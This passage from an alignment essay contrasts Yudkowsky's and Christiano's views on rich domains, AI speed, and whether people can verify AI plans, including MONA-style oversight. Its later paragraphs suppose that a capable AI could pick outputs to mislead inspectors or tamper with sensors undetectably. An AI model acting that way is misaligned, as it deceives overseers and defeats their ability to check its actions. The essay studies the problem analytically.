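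Yudkowsky believes this would often happen in rich domains. *Rich domain* defines these as domains that are too large and irregular for people to search for all the best strategies, and where known rules don't easily rule out surprising outcomes. Tic-tac-toe is the opposite. According to Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, even a perfect player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategy. Chess and Go are somewhere in between, with more possibilities than anyone can search but fixed rules and a clear maximum score. Medicine, engineering and politics are much richer.

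People have repeatedly been wrong to think they already knew the main ways of solving a problem, which supports Yudkowsky's view. But some limits are well established. One example, from *Strong uncontainability*, is that no amount of intelligence should make it possible to turn lead into gold with non-radioactive chemicals. A domain's richness also doesn't show how much better its undiscovered strategies are. Arbital points out that an AI less competent than people can still surprise them by searching an unfamiliar part of a domain, so a strange strategy may be a bad one.

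#### Ordinary steps, speed and explanation

Christiano expects early AI systems that transform the world to learn smaller tasks with quick feedback and then combine them in large projects, at first with many people involved. Human achievements often work this way. Thousands of researchers might be quite likely to cure a disease in 50 years, even though no single researcher is likely to cure it in an afternoon. Whether a cure counts as unlikely therefore depends on whose behaviour the base distribution covers, and for how long. The AI proof on 3SUM gives Christiano's view some support, because it modified a 1982 method and a student had come close to the same idea. The computer-designed radio chips give it less support, because engineers have no similar series of familiar steps leading to the layouts.

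A system can also be valuable by doing human-like work faster and more cheaply. Christiano thinks these advantages could transform the world well before AI needs to understand much that people don't. Suppose a research programme would take people 30 years, including 10 years of experiments that nobody can speed up. An AI that took only human-like actions but did the remaining work 50 times as fast would finish the programme in 10.4 years.

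Speed doesn't change the share of gain kept, because a plain imitator would be just as fast. It does make the loss easier to accept, since a fast system could be extremely useful even without most of the benefit of search. But a faster system also makes more decisions. If it makes 50 times as many in a year as the humans it imitates would, with the same average harm per decision, it does 50 times as much harm.

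Explanation can make strange options familiar, as it did when Go professionals studied AlphaGo's moves. The person from the 10th century could learn why an air conditioner works, and could also switch one on and feel the cold air. Christiano argues that in almost every area of research and development, checking an idea is much easier than producing it. In MONA, the overseer relies on a similar advantage when it judges steps it would not have thought of.

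Yudkowsky doubts that people could check the most important plans. MIRI's essay argues that a plan's effects pass through a world nobody fully understands, and that a sufficiently capable AI could choose its outputs to mislead the people inspecting them. Yudkowsky argues that if people understood every effect of an AI's actions in advance, the AI would have to be much weaker than they are in that domain. Christiano thinks Yudkowsky is overconfident about this, but he also lists ways in which checking could fail. For example, an AI might tamper with sensors using facts so unfamiliar that people wouldn't notice the tampering even after studying the plan for a very long time.

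Air conditioners show how difficult a complete check can be. Engineers in the 20th century understood how the machines cooled a room, but filled many of them with gases that damage the ozone layer, and scientists recognized the danger only decades later. A correct explanation of the cooling would have persuaded almost anyone without revealing the harm. A restriction to human-like options wouldn't have prevented the harm either, because people chose those gases themselves.
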